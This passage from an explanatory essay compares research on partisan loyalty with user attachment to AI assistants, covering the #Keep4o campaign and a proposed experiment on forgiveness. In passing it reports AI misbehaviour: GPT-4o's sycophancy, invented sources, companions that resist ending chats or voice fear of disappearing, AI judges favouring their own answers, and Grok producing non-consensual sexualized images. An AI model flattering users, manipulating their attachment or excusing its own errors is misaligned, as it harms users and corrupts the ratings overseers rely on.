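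Even so, people needed less convincing to accept a statement that favored their team. So a motive can bias judgment without any difference in knowledge, even when the loyalty formed minutes earlier and is based on a fake test. The experiments don't show how much of the gap between real Republicans and Democrats comes from motive, since real partisans also differ in knowledge.

A defender of the theory of motivated reasoning could still object that most experiments use issues participants don't care much about. Velez and Liu answered this in *Confronting Core Issues* (2024) by tailoring the experiment to each person. According to *The Fairest Test*, Velez's later account of the work, they asked people which political issues mattered to them and had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against their positions. Mildly worded arguments made people less certain and weakened their attitudes,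 even on issues they cared about deeply, but vitriolic arguments hardened their views.

The tone of criticism may therefore matter as much as its content. If attached users of an AI assistant react the same way, a calm report of its misbehavior could lower their approval, while an article mocking people who love chatbots could raise it. No one has tested this with users, and an attack on a political conviction may feel more personal than an attack on a product.

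### Do people mean what they tell pollsters?

All this assumes people give their real opinions. In expressive responding, a person answers a survey to show support for their side rather than to say what they believe. A Republican who thinks the economy is getting worse might tell a pollster that it is improving because the president is a Republican. If many people did this, supporters could privately lose confidence long before their ratings fell.

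After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans and Democrats swapped views of the economy. In November 2024 Democrats were much more positive about it, but by April 2025 Republicans were. This swap looks like people cheering for their side. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientist Matthew Graham tested whether it was.

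In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,800 American adults to predict official figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published, so nobody could look up the answers. He offered a randomly chosen group $2 for a correct answer, which gave anyone answering only to support their party a reason to give their best guess instead. Republicans' predictions were 0.44 standard deviations more optimistic than Democrats' without the payment and 0.38 with it, a drop small enough to be chance.

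The payment made people spend longer on the questions and look up more information, but the two parties still reached different conclusions. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine. He adds that one study can't rule out a small amount of expressive responding, and that paying for correct answers has narrowed partisan gaps in some earlier research. Even where payment narrows the gap, it may do so by making people think more carefully, in which case their first answer was biased but not a lie.

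Two dollars is also a small reward for giving up a chance to support one's side. And the method doesn't work for approval itself, because whether someone approves of a president has no correct answer to reward. Some people may answer partly to show which side they are on. Fewer people see a thumbs up for an AI assistant than a published poll, so users may have less reason to show support this way, except perhaps when they think the company is deciding whether to withdraw a model they love.

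### What each mechanism does to a falling rating

Harsh scrutiny of bad news delays a fall in approval but doesn't prevent it. A supporter who finds reasons to reject three out of four reports needs four times as many to change their mind. Reasonable trust in a good record also causes a delay, and the fall that follows may be abrupt. In the example of the long-time user, the estimated chance that the assistant is untrustworthy rises from 5% to 17% after one report, 46% after two and 77% after three. A company that saw approval barely change after the first report could wrongly conclude that its users didn't mind. If approval then dropped after the third, the company might blame that incident alone.

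Shifting blame away from the assistant can keep a user's rating from falling at all. If a user already accepts that the assistant misbehaved but blames someone else, more evidence of the misbehavior won't lower the rating. The rating is likely to fall only when the user can no longer find anyone else to blame, and Bisgaard's participants readily found someone.

Expressive responding only hides a loss of confidence that has already happened. People who have privately lost confidence may keep giving good ratings while they use the assistant less or cancel a subscription, so a company could see the change in their behavior before it appears in surveys. Graham's results suggest that such concealment is limited, at least on questions about the economy.

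Some supporters accept both the bad news and the blame, and still approve because they think the alternative is worse.

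## What changes when people think the other side is worse?

People who use the lesser-evil defense stay loyal to a president or party because they think the other side would be worse. Unlike people who reject bad news or shift the blame, they don't have to think well of the president. They may therefore rate their own side poorly in a poll and still say they prefer it to the other.

### How both ratings can fall without changing the choice

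Groenendyk (2011), in *Justifying Party Identification*, proposed that people's party loyalties are much more stable than their opinions because partisans protect their loyalty by telling themselves the other party is worse. An alternative explanation is that partisans learn sensibly from experience, and a single disappointment counts for little against a long record. An experiment designed to create a conflict between people's party and their own opinions supported Groenendyk's explanation, as did data from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters.

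Groenendyk (2018), in *Competing Motives in a Polarized Electorate*, returned to those surveys and found that partisans had come to rate their own party less favorably and have more mixed feelings about it, while also becoming more negative about the other party. Groenendyk argues that people want to be good citizens, who notice when their party lets them down, but also good partisans, and that thinking worse of the other party lets them be both.

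Suppose a voter rates each party from 0 to 100 before and after several years of bad news:

| | Own party | Other party | Lead of own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| After | 60 | 20 | 40 |

These numbers are invented. The voter now rates their own party a quarter lower, but still 40 points above the other party, so they have no more reason to switch than before.

Survey trends can't show that people lowered their opinion of the other party in order to stay loyal to their own. The other party may have moved further from their views, or people may have become more cynical about politics in general. Someone who judged the other party to be worse without any motivated reasoning would also stay loyal.

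### Hostility makes people less responsive to evidence

Disliking a rival may also change how people react to bad news about their own side. In *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* (2025), Kim tested this in two experiments with 6,020 Americans. The topic was the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), a health care law that divides Republicans and Democrats.

In the first experiment, 1,514 people read an article arguing that the law was making health costs grow faster, an article arguing the opposite, or an unrelated text. Republicans and Democrats both moved toward the view in the article they read, even when it contradicted their party's position. On average, the articles reduced the gap between the parties' attitudes to the law by about four points on a 100-point scale. The effects had mostly faded 80 days later, but those of unwelcome information faded no faster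 than those of welcome information.

The articles also changed people's ratings of Barack Obama's handling of health care, but not clearly their ratings of his performance overall.

In the second experiment, with 4,506 people, Kim randomly assigned partisans to write about one of two topics before they read anything. Some wrote about why their own party dissatisfied them, and others about why they preferred their party and disliked the other one. Some of the articles contained insults, such as a version of the article defending the law that called Republicans in Washington "idiotic". Kim counted the setting as hostile if people had written about disliking the other party, read an article with insults, or both. The table shows how far attitudes to the law moved toward the article, in points out of 100.

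| Setting | Article that suited the reader's party | Article that went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Not hostile | 4 | 6 |
| Hostile | 7 | 3 |

In the hostile settings, the same facts pushed the parties about five points further apart. In one comparison, a politely worded article in favor of the law raised support by six points among Republicans who had criticized their own party, but had no effect on those who had written about disliking Democrats.

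The writing tasks changed people's opinion of the law only if they then read an article about it. So hostility made people respond less to the article without changing their initial support, and a survey taken before they read it would have missed the difference. If rivalry between AI companies has a similar effect, an assistant's ratings could look normal until it misbehaves, and then fall less than they should.

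Because Kim assigned the writing tasks at random, the two groups did not differ in what they already knew or valued. This answers the objection that partisans reject bad news only because they have read different things. But the task meant to create hostility toward the rival party also asked people to praise their own, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disliking the rival. The comparison group had just listed their own party's faults, which may have made them unusually open-minded, though people in the first experiment reacted much the same way without any writing task. Kim didn't check whether the second experiment's effects lasted.

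### How many voters desert a candidate who breaks the rules?

In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) studied how willing voters are to punish undemocratic conduct. They asked 1,691 Americans to make 16 choices between pairs of invented candidates for a state legislature. The candidates differed in traits such as age, profession, party and policies. In some pairs, one candidate also took an undemocratic position, such as wanting to prosecute journalists or ignore court rulings.

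Graham and Svolik assume that each voter gives a candidate a score, *u*, and votes for the one with the higher score:

u = −Σ αₖ(xₖ − cₖ)² − δM

Here *xₖ* is the voter's preferred position on issue *k*, *cₖ* is the candidate's position, and *αₖ* is how much the voter cares about that issue. *M* measures how undemocratic the candidate is, and *δ* is how much the voter cares about democracy. Suppose a voter rates a candidate 30 points above the opponent, and the candidate then takes an undemocratic position that lowers that rating by 20 points. The lead shrinks to 10, but the vote stays the same, because a vote changes only when the loss is larger than the lead.

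When neither candidate took an undemocratic position, 63.1% of people chose their own party's candidate over the other party's. That share fell to 54.8% when their own party's candidate took such a position, which means about 13% of the candidate's supporters deserted. Most strong partisans stayed loyal, but enough independents who leaned toward a party deserted to defeat the candidate.

An undemocratic candidate lost 15.9% of voters when the two candidates' policies were the same or their differences canceled out, but a much smaller share when their policies were as far apart as possible. This fits the lesser-evil defense, because voters will tolerate more misconduct when they would lose more by electing the rival.

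But the lesser-evil defense can't be the only reason people forgive their own side, because voters were lenient even when both candidates came from the same party. In those contests, an undemocratic candidate lost 13.3% of voters, compared with 10.4% in contests between parties, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. Voters also judged their own party's candidates more leniently than the other party's in same-party contests, where the winning party was already settled. Across the experiment, Graham and Svolik estimate that voters punished undemocratic positions about half as heavily in their own party as in the other.

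A real election in Montana gave a similar result. In 2017, Greg Gianforte, the Republican candidate for Congress, assaulted a journalist the evening before the vote. Many people had already voted by mail, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted after hearing the news. They estimate that Gianforte lost 3.6 percentage points among election-day voters because of the assault. The loss was concentrated in politically moderate precincts, with little sign of it in heavily Republican ones. Gianforte won by six points. The 3.6-point estimate is based on only 87 precincts, and precinct totals can't show which individuals changed their minds.

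### People who keep their vote may still lose their attachment

Someone who votes for a candidate who acts undemocratically may not mind the conduct, or may be appalled by it but still prefer the candidate to the rival. *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments* (Aarslew, 2026) separated these possibilities by asking people both how they would vote and how supportive they felt toward each party.

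In three experiments, about 8,800 Americans read about an imaginary election. In the first, a party won either fairly or by cheating, through misinformation or mail-in ballot fraud. The second added gerrymandering, in which a party redraws electoral districts to its advantage. The table compares the reactions of people who read that their own party broke the rules with those of people who read that it won fairly. Aarslew measured support for the parties on a scale from 0 to 10, converted here to a 100-point scale.

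| What the reader's own party did | Support for own party | Support for other party | Share voting for other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation or ballot fraud (first experiment) | Down 28 points | Up 8 points | Up 6.4 percentage points |
| Gerrymandering (second experiment) | Down 4.4 points | No clear change | Up 2 percentage points |

Support for the party and the share of votes are measured in different units, so one can't be divided by the other. Still, a pollster who asked only about voting would have concluded that ballot fraud hardly bothered people, when it had greatly weakened their attachment to the party. When Aarslew also let people choose an independent candidate, most of those who abandoned their party chose the independent over the other side.

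In the first experiment, people who read that their own party had cheated became friendlier to the other party. This fits poorly with Groenendyk's theory that people protect their loyalty by thinking worse of the other party, which predicts that they would become more hostile to it. Perhaps people need time to convince themselves that the other party is worse, or perhaps this defense doesn't work against something as blatant as fraud. The results fit better with a simpler version of the defense, in which people stay with their party because they already preferred it by a wide margin.

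The other party's conduct also affected how people felt about their own party. Those who read that the other party had cheated rated their own about seven points higher than those who read that the other party had won fairly, even though their own party had done nothing to earn the increase. If users of AI assistants react the same way, a scandal at one company could raise the ratings of its rivals.

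The third experiment presented news of gerrymandering as a report from either Fox News, which has a mostly conservative audience, or MSNBC, which has a mostly liberal one. People's support for their party fell by about four points when the report came from a channel on their own side, and by about half as much when it came from the other side. Most of the differences between the channels could be due to chance.

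In all three experiments, people read about an imaginary event and immediately reported their feelings, after being asked to answer based on what they had read. That may have exaggerated the drop, and it can't show whether the drop would last. But Aarslew cites earlier research that found Republicans on Twitter became less likely to identify themselves with their party after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and that the change lasted.

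Party loyalty can have limits even if people rarely reach them. Coppock, Green and Porter (2026) asked partisans to imagine events that favored the other party, and 12% said they would switch, compared with 5% of those who imagined things staying as they were. Their actual party loyalties were unchanged afterward.

### What a choice between two answers can't show

When companies train a reward model on people's choices between two answers, the usual formula depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. If answer A has a score of 3 and answer B has a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 88% of the time. If both answers get much worse and their scores fall to −1 and −3, the prediction is still 88%. The choices show which answer people prefer, but not whether they think either is good. For example, if two versions of an assistant invent sources equally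 often, users' choices between them may reveal nothing about the invented sources.

A company could instead ask users to rate one answer on its own. This can pick up a decline that affects every version, but someone whose opinion of an assistant falls from 80 to 60 might still give a thumbs up. A scale from 0 to 10 would be more likely to show the change, as it did in Aarslew's experiments.

People can also answer a question about one thing by comparing it with another. A supporter asked whether a president is doing a good job may think about who would otherwise be in office, even though the question doesn't mention an opponent. This could explain why some Republicans in the Ipsos survey disapproved of Trump's handling of inflation but approved of him overall. Users might likewise give an assistant a thumbs up because its answer seemed better than what they would have got elsewhere. A company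 could test this by asking some users to rate the assistant and others to rate it "compared with the alternatives", then checking whether the ratings differ.

Continued use is also an implicit comparison, since it shows only that someone prefers the assistant to whatever else they could do.

### What would an AI user compare an assistant with?

A user who is unhappy with ChatGPT might compare it with a rival such as Claude or Gemini. This is easier than comparing presidents, because the user can ask two assistants the same question and read both answers. A mistaken belief that the rivals are worse should therefore be easier to correct, if the user is willing to try them. Users can also drop one assistant without committing to another. Aarslew's participants were more willing to choose an independent than the other party, so users may be quicker to leave an assistant than voters are to leave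 a party.

Comparing products doesn't help when they all have the same fault. If every leading assistant flatters its users, someone who dislikes flattery has no better product to move to, and the companies won't lose users to competitors over it.

Users attached to a particular model may compare it more with its replacement than with other companies' models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, many users protested. They could have known that GPT-4o was prone to flattery and still preferred it to a successor they found cold. In that case, their support for GPT-4o would have partly reflected their opinion of GPT-5.

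For other users, the alternative is no assistant at all. A lonely person may have nobody else to talk to late at night, and someone who can't afford a lawyer may have no other source of legal advice. They could keep using an assistant after it gives them bad advice, and even rate it highly, because some help seems better than none. They could do this without feeling hostile toward a rival, and perhaps without feeling attached to the assistant.

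### Does rivalry between AI products affect ratings?

No known study directly measures whether rivalry between AI products changes how users rate them. The closest evidence concerns rivalry between countries. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate a chatbot introduced as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Before the conversation, participants had less human-like trust in the supposedly Chinese chatbot but just as much trust in its ability to do the job. The label had no clear effect on how much the chatbot changed their opinions or on their feelings.

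This suggests that an unwelcome label may matter less once people start using a product. But Liu and colleagues invented both brands, so nobody was already attached to either. They also measured persuasion, not whether people forgave one chatbot for misbehavior they would have punished in the other.

Other tests compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 while hiding their names. Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers, had 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations about personal subjects such as dating and difficult decisions. Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with the rest tied. They noted some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. When they rated each model separately, they gave the two very similar overall ratings.

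People preferred GPT-4o in about 408 conversations and the other model in about 366. If they liked the two models equally, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the preference is less clear than Surge AI claims. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes a less formal test, which also produced split results among users who posted their scores online.

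Hiding the assistants' names helps show what people think of the answers themselves, but it also removes what could make a user loyal. To measure the effect of rivalry, researchers would need to show the same answers to users who are attached to one assistant and users who aren't, with the names visible to half of each group. If attached users forgave an error only when they knew their favorite assistant had made it, loyalty would be the likely reason. Putting the wrong name on some answers would help rule out the possibility that these users recognized the assistant's style and liked it.

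Researchers have run similar experiments with AI models as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude chose its own answers 46.7% of the time when the names were hidden and 60% when they were visible, while ChatGPT's rate fell from 50% to about 45%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that showing the names made AI judges slightly less biased toward their own model on average. These results don't measure human loyalty, but they show that revealing a name can raise or lower ratings, so a company can't assume its brand always helps its scores.

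## Do users become loyal to an AI model as voters do to a party?

Some users become attached enough to an AI model to campaign for it, as thousands did for GPT-4o. Their loyalty resembles a voter's in some ways, but research on these users has measured their grief and anger when a company takes a model away, not how much bad behavior they will tolerate from it. Studies suggest that loyal customers can lose patience when a product does serious harm, and can even become unusually harsh.

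### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests started within hours, many of them on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored the model for paying customers.

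Those customers didn't always get the model they had picked. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional subjects. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that newer models offered the warmth people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Protests resumed, and some users tried to build their own copies of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

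*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language #Keep4o posts written by 381 accounts between August 6 and 14, 2025. About 27% expressed a relationship with GPT-4o, such as treating it as a companion. About 13% expressed practical dependence, such as relying on it for work, and 6% expressed both. The 13% figure is probably too high, because it includes posts about feeling understood and validated. Only 55 posts, or 4%, were about productivity.

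These are percentages of posts, not people, and ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts. The share also depends on who is posting. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) looked at 150 posts from the first two days and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

Wu's much larger study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu had a language model sort the posts by topic, reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and demands. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the style or quality of the replies, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. (A post could count toward two reasons.) So trust or a relationship was the most common reason, but most of these posts mentioned neither. Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, and hasn't finished checking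 the topics or demands.

### Whom did users blame?

Users directed much of their anger at the company. Of the 598 replies in Lai's collection, nearly half went to Altman's account or OpenAI's. One user asked others not to hate even GPT-5, because "It's not its fault that OpenAI is greedy." In 46% of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42%, they asked for access to GPT-4o.

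OpenAI removed the model, so users who blamed the company were right. Their reaction resembles the blame-shifting that Bisgaard found among partisans, but it may not be the same thing. A better test is whom users blame when the assistant itself starts behaving in a way they dislike.

Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, studied people in close relationships with AI companions, most of them on general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. They analyzed nearly 42,000 Reddit posts and comments, surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. When an update made a companion colder or more likely to refuse requests, people generally saw the change as something the company had done to the companion. One described their companion as "lobotomized". Another said they could excuse a lot of glitches because the companion was "a digital entity".

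Companies do control how their models behave, so this view is also partly correct. But a user who holds it can dislike what an assistant does without thinking less of the assistant. It's unclear how such a user would rate a bad reply. They might give a thumbs down to complain to the company, or a thumbs up out of loyalty to the assistant.

People with no known attachment to a chatbot also make excuses for it. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), participants described how they would react to various chatbot errors. In about 12% of the reactions to a factual mistake, they blamed human error, such as unclear input, and in 18% they called the mistake minor. Researchers would therefore have to show that attached users make more excuses than other people.

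Users can be attached to an AI and still criticize it. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) examined posts that users of companion chatbots wrote on bug forums between 2017 and 2021, before large language models were common. More than 10% of the posts contained the words "I love", including 311 uses of "in love with", alongside reports of things going wrong. Because people go to bug forums to report problems, these posts can't show how many attached users keep quiet about the problems they see.

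### How many users are attached?

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% measures how many users chose GPT-4o each day, so it doesn't show that hardly anyone was attached to the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that it represents about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT has 100 million daily users.

Most users couldn't choose GPT-4o because only paying customers had access. If 5% of users paid (an invented figure), the 0.1% of all users who chose it on a given day would be 2% of those who could. A daily count also misses people who talked to the model once a week, had already left ChatGPT, or had given up after OpenAI started switching models in emotional conversations. It doesn't include people who were attached to ChatGPT in general or to a character they had carried over to a newer model. But it does include people who chose GPT-4o out of habit or because it suited their creative writing.

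OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) comes closer to measuring attachment. It estimates that about 0.15% of users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in a given week. OpenAI was looking for worrying cases, such as attachment at the expense of real-world relationships, so milder bonds wouldn't count. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much broader measure from a survey of 2,026 British adults. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, and 8% did so weekly, though many of these users may have felt no lasting bond.

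A small group of attached users can't create much of an approval floor. Suppose 0.15% of users are attached and always give a thumbs up. Even if they rate replies 20 times as often as everyone else, they supply only about 3% of all ratings. If 8% of users were attached and behaved the same way, they would supply about 63%. An app built for companionship could plausibly have 8% or more attached users, while a general-purpose assistant may have a far smaller share.

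A group too small to affect average ratings can still influence a company. The users who protested GPT-4o's removal got it back within days and kept it for another six months.

### A month with an AI that seeks a relationship

Posts and interviews come from people who are already attached, but Kirk and colleagues tracked attachment as it developed. They randomly assigned those 2,026 adults to different versions of an AI and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

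The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

There were five versions of the model, with λ ranging from −1 to 1. A positive λ made the model seek a relationship with the user by joking, claiming to have feelings and experiences, and showing interest in them. A negative λ made it formal and distant.

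After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the lead was four points. About half of the change came from people finding the relationship-seeking AI less engaging, and the rest from people finding the distant one more engaging. Participants found the two kinds equally helpful throughout.

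Meanwhile, attachment grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they were that their conversations had ended. Their sadness rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the AI. At the end of the month, those who had talked to a relationship-seeking version also wanted future AI companionship more, by about six points. Yet their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to a distant version.

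Kirk and colleagues classified 23.4% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. But relationship-seeking behavior added only about one such person for every 20 exposed to it, so most of the group would probably have shown the same pattern with a distant AI. Some may also have been classified this way by chance, because the classification depends on whether each person's answers drifted up or down over a month.

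The averages are more informative, and they complicate the comparison with loyal voters. Attachment seems to keep approval up among presidents' supporters, but in this experiment, ratings of the relationship-seeking AI slipped while attachment to it grew. If the same happens with commercial assistants, continued use could be a worse guide to quality than ratings, since people would keep returning to something they enjoyed less. However, the AI didn't start to misbehave during the experiment, so we can't tell from the results how people attached to it would have rated it if it had.

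### How users differ from voters

Many voters support the same party for most of their adult lives. Lee and colleagues' interviewees had been with their AI companions for an average of 9.9 months, and the longest relationship had lasted 28 months. Nobody could have used GPT-4o in ChatGPT for more than 21 months. The experiment with Team Spain and Team Greece showed that a short bond can still affect judgment, but such a bond has had less time to survive disappointments. When a company retires a model, users' attachment to it also has to end or move elsewhere, whereas a party usually outlasts its leaders.

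A voter who switches parties may upset friends and family but doesn't have to rebuild anything, whereas someone who leaves an AI assistant may lose saved conversations and a way of working that took months to develop. Some of Lee and colleagues' interviewees limited this loss by keeping written records of their companion's memories and personality, which they used to recreate it on a rival company's platform. Others thought this was impossible. One user in Lai's study said of a companion named Rui that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

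A fall in a chatbot's market share does not necessarily show that users switch far more readily than voters do. According to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026, while the market grew by 152%. If both figures measure daily use, use of ChatGPT rose by about 65% (2.52 × 45.3 ÷ 69.1 = 1.65). Its share could have fallen that far without any users leaving, if enough new users chose other apps.

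Users also have much more personal experience of an assistant than voters have of a president. Few voters have met the president, so they depend on news reports and on changes in their own lives that may have little to do with the president. A user may have had hundreds of conversations with an assistant, which helps them notice when it becomes colder or less accurate with them. It could also make them too quick to dismiss reports that the assistant harmed somebody else, because it has never treated them that way.

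Elections make voters choose between organized rival parties, but users can have several assistants at once. The #Keep4o protesters opposed the company that had made the model they loved, not supporters of rival products. Only 2% of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives.

Some of these users, however, have a group identity to defend. The Reddit forum that Lee and colleagues studied, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, has more than 75,000 members, and they responded forcefully when outsiders mocked them. In Wu's study, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to the stigma against GPT-4o's users or their relationships with AI. Members of such a group could take criticism of the model as criticism of themselves, much as a party's supporters can be offended by an attack on the party.

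The biggest difference may be that an assistant can reply to each user. A president can't comfort every disappointed supporter, but an assistant that has just invented a source can apologize, offer an explanation and praise the user for noticing. Bisgaard's partisans had to come up with their own excuses, while an assistant can supply one that fits the conversation. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants also described AI companions that were reluctant to end a chat or said they were afraid of disappearing, and this apparent vulnerability often strengthened the bond. This could make users more loyal than voters, although people's attachment to AI is much newer than their attachment to parties.

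### When loyal customers turn harshest

Users are also customers, and marketing researchers have studied how loyal customers react when a product turns out to be dangerous. Germann, Grewal and colleagues did so in *Product recalls and the moderating role of brand commitment* (2014), using a laboratory experiment and an event study, a method that usually tracks a company's share price around an announcement. Customers committed to the brand reacted less negatively than others to minor recalls but more negatively to severe ones.

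Penn State's *Brand loyalty not always a benefit, study finds* defines a severe recall as one for a product that could seriously injure or kill someone. The researchers suggest that committed customers expect more from the brand and see a dangerous product as a "breach of contract". Commitment also protected the brand when it was unclear how serious the problem was.

*Understanding Consumer Responses to Product Recalls* analyzed Twitter posts about 316 recalls by 80 brands. Brands that people saw as warm received fewer negative comments, while brands that people saw as competent received more. If this applies to AI, users may be more forgiving of a friendly companion than of an assistant they rely on for accurate answers. But this is a correlation, and it may arise because warm and competent brands sell different kinds of products.

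There is less research on harmful products than on service failures. *A systematic review of brand transgression, service failure recovery and product-harm crisis* (Khamitov, Grégoire and Suri, 2019) covered 236 articles, of which 141 were about service failures and 29 about harmful products.

A recall also differs from most AI misbehavior because it comes with an official notice that the product is defective. A user who is flattered into a bad decision by an assistant gets no such notice, and may never be sure the assistant was at fault. The customer studies therefore suggest that attached users would forgive many small or ambiguous lapses but react more angrily than other users to a serious, undeniable one. If so, their ratings would be a poor early warning of worsening behavior, but might fall very fast once the harm became public.

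The clearest recent scandal with usage figures doesn't fit this pattern. In January 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, flooded the social network X with sexualized images of real people, made at users' request without the consent of the people shown. Governments and the public were outraged. Yet according to Apptopia, Grok's share of daily chatbot app use rose from 12% in December to 15.2% in January. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026), also using Apptopia's data, reports a rise from 14% to 17.8%. Reuters' January figures for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to about 100%, so they are probably shares of those three apps alone.

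Loyalty is an unlikely explanation for this growth, since a bigger share suggests new users or heavier use, not just existing users staying. An analyst told Reuters that the main reason was probably promotion on X, which Musk also owns. Kantrowitz (2026) reports that downloads surged as the story broke. The publicity may have helped, and some people may have wanted to make such images themselves. The harm fell mainly on the people in the pictures, not on the users who requested them. A company that judged Grok by its growth would have missed the problem even if no users were loyal to it.

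### What the GPT-4o protests leave open

GPT-4o had known faults when users campaigned for it. OpenAI had withdrawn one version in April 2025 for being too sycophantic. OpenAI also reported in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer unsuitable replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the protesters' complaint that newer models had lost their empathy. They put GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm, and had an AI judge score 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

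| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.7 | 9.3 |

GPT-4o was about as empathetic as the newer GPT-5-mini and somewhat more careful with advice, but worse at recognizing a crisis. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. The AI judge that gave these scores may have missed qualities users cared about, such as humor and spontaneity. GPT-5-mini is also smaller than the model that replaced GPT-4o for most people.

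People campaigned to keep GPT-4o, a model that was more likely to miss an emergency, but they hadn't necessarily forgiven that flaw. Most had probably never had such an emergency while using it, and they may not have known about the problem. Others may have noticed the flattery and liked it. The protests show how strongly some users objected to losing GPT-4o, but not whether they would have lowered their ratings if its behavior toward them had worsened.

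### An experiment that would test forgiveness

Researchers could test whether users become loyal to a model by adding a lapse to Kirk and colleagues' design. They would randomly assign people to use either a warm, relationship-seeking assistant or a reserved one for a month. In the last week, half of each group would see the assistant invent a source for a factual claim and then receive a notice that the source didn't exist. The other half would get an accurate answer. Everyone would rate the assistant afterward.

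The analysis could use this formula:

rating = a + bL + cW + d(L × W)

*L* is 1 for people who saw the lapse and 0 for everyone else. *W* is 1 for people who had the warm assistant and 0 for those who had the reserved one. The lapse changes ratings by *b* in the reserved group and by *b* + *d* in the warm group, so *d* measures how much more forgiving the warm group is. This table uses invented ratings to show three possible results.

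| Result | Reserved assistant: accurate answer → lapse | Warm assistant: accurate answer → lapse | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm group forgives more | 70 → 55 | 75 → 70 | +10 |
| Both groups react alike | 70 → 55 | 75 → 60 | 0 |
| Warm group is harsher | 70 → 55 | 75 → 50 | −10 |

The comparison needs people who get an accurate answer, because their ratings show how users rate each assistant without a lapse. If both groups react alike to the lapse, the warm assistant still has the higher rating afterward, 60 against 55. Someone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that its users were more forgiving, when they had started from a higher rating.

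Because assignment was random, the two groups wouldn't differ in what they knew or believed beforehand. But people might forgive the warm assistant because its manner is pleasant, not because they had become attached to it. To check, researchers could show the same lapse to people who had talked to the warm assistant only once. If they were just as forgiving, a month of attachment would have made no difference.

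The researchers would also need to measure attachment directly. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) has suitable questions, such as whether people consider their AI companion irreplaceable and whether they would become restless without it. *Who's Sorry Now* has questions about the effects of an error, including whether people would be angry, stop using the chatbot or trust its next answer. Participants should also describe what went wrong in their own words, so that researchers can distinguish people who excused the lapse from those who didn't understand it.

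If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the study would need more than 3,100 people, about 780 in each of the four groups, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 5 points. Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment had about 2,000 people. Its effects on attachment were modest, so the true *d* might be smaller than 5 points.

A month in an experiment can't create the kind of bond that led people to campaign for GPT-4o, so researchers could run a second version comparing people already attached to an assistant with equally frequent users who aren't. The researchers would vary which assistant they told participants was responsible for the lapse, as they would to measure the effect of rivalry. This version would involve real loyalty, but it would be weaker evidence about cause and effect because attached users might still differ from the others in ways that are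 hard to measure.

Both versions should include lapses of different severity, since commitment had opposite effects on customers' reactions to minor and severe recalls. Researchers can't ethically let an assistant endanger participants, so for the most serious cases they could ask people to read about a real incident involving their assistant. People may react less strongly, however, to harm they read about than to harm they suffer.

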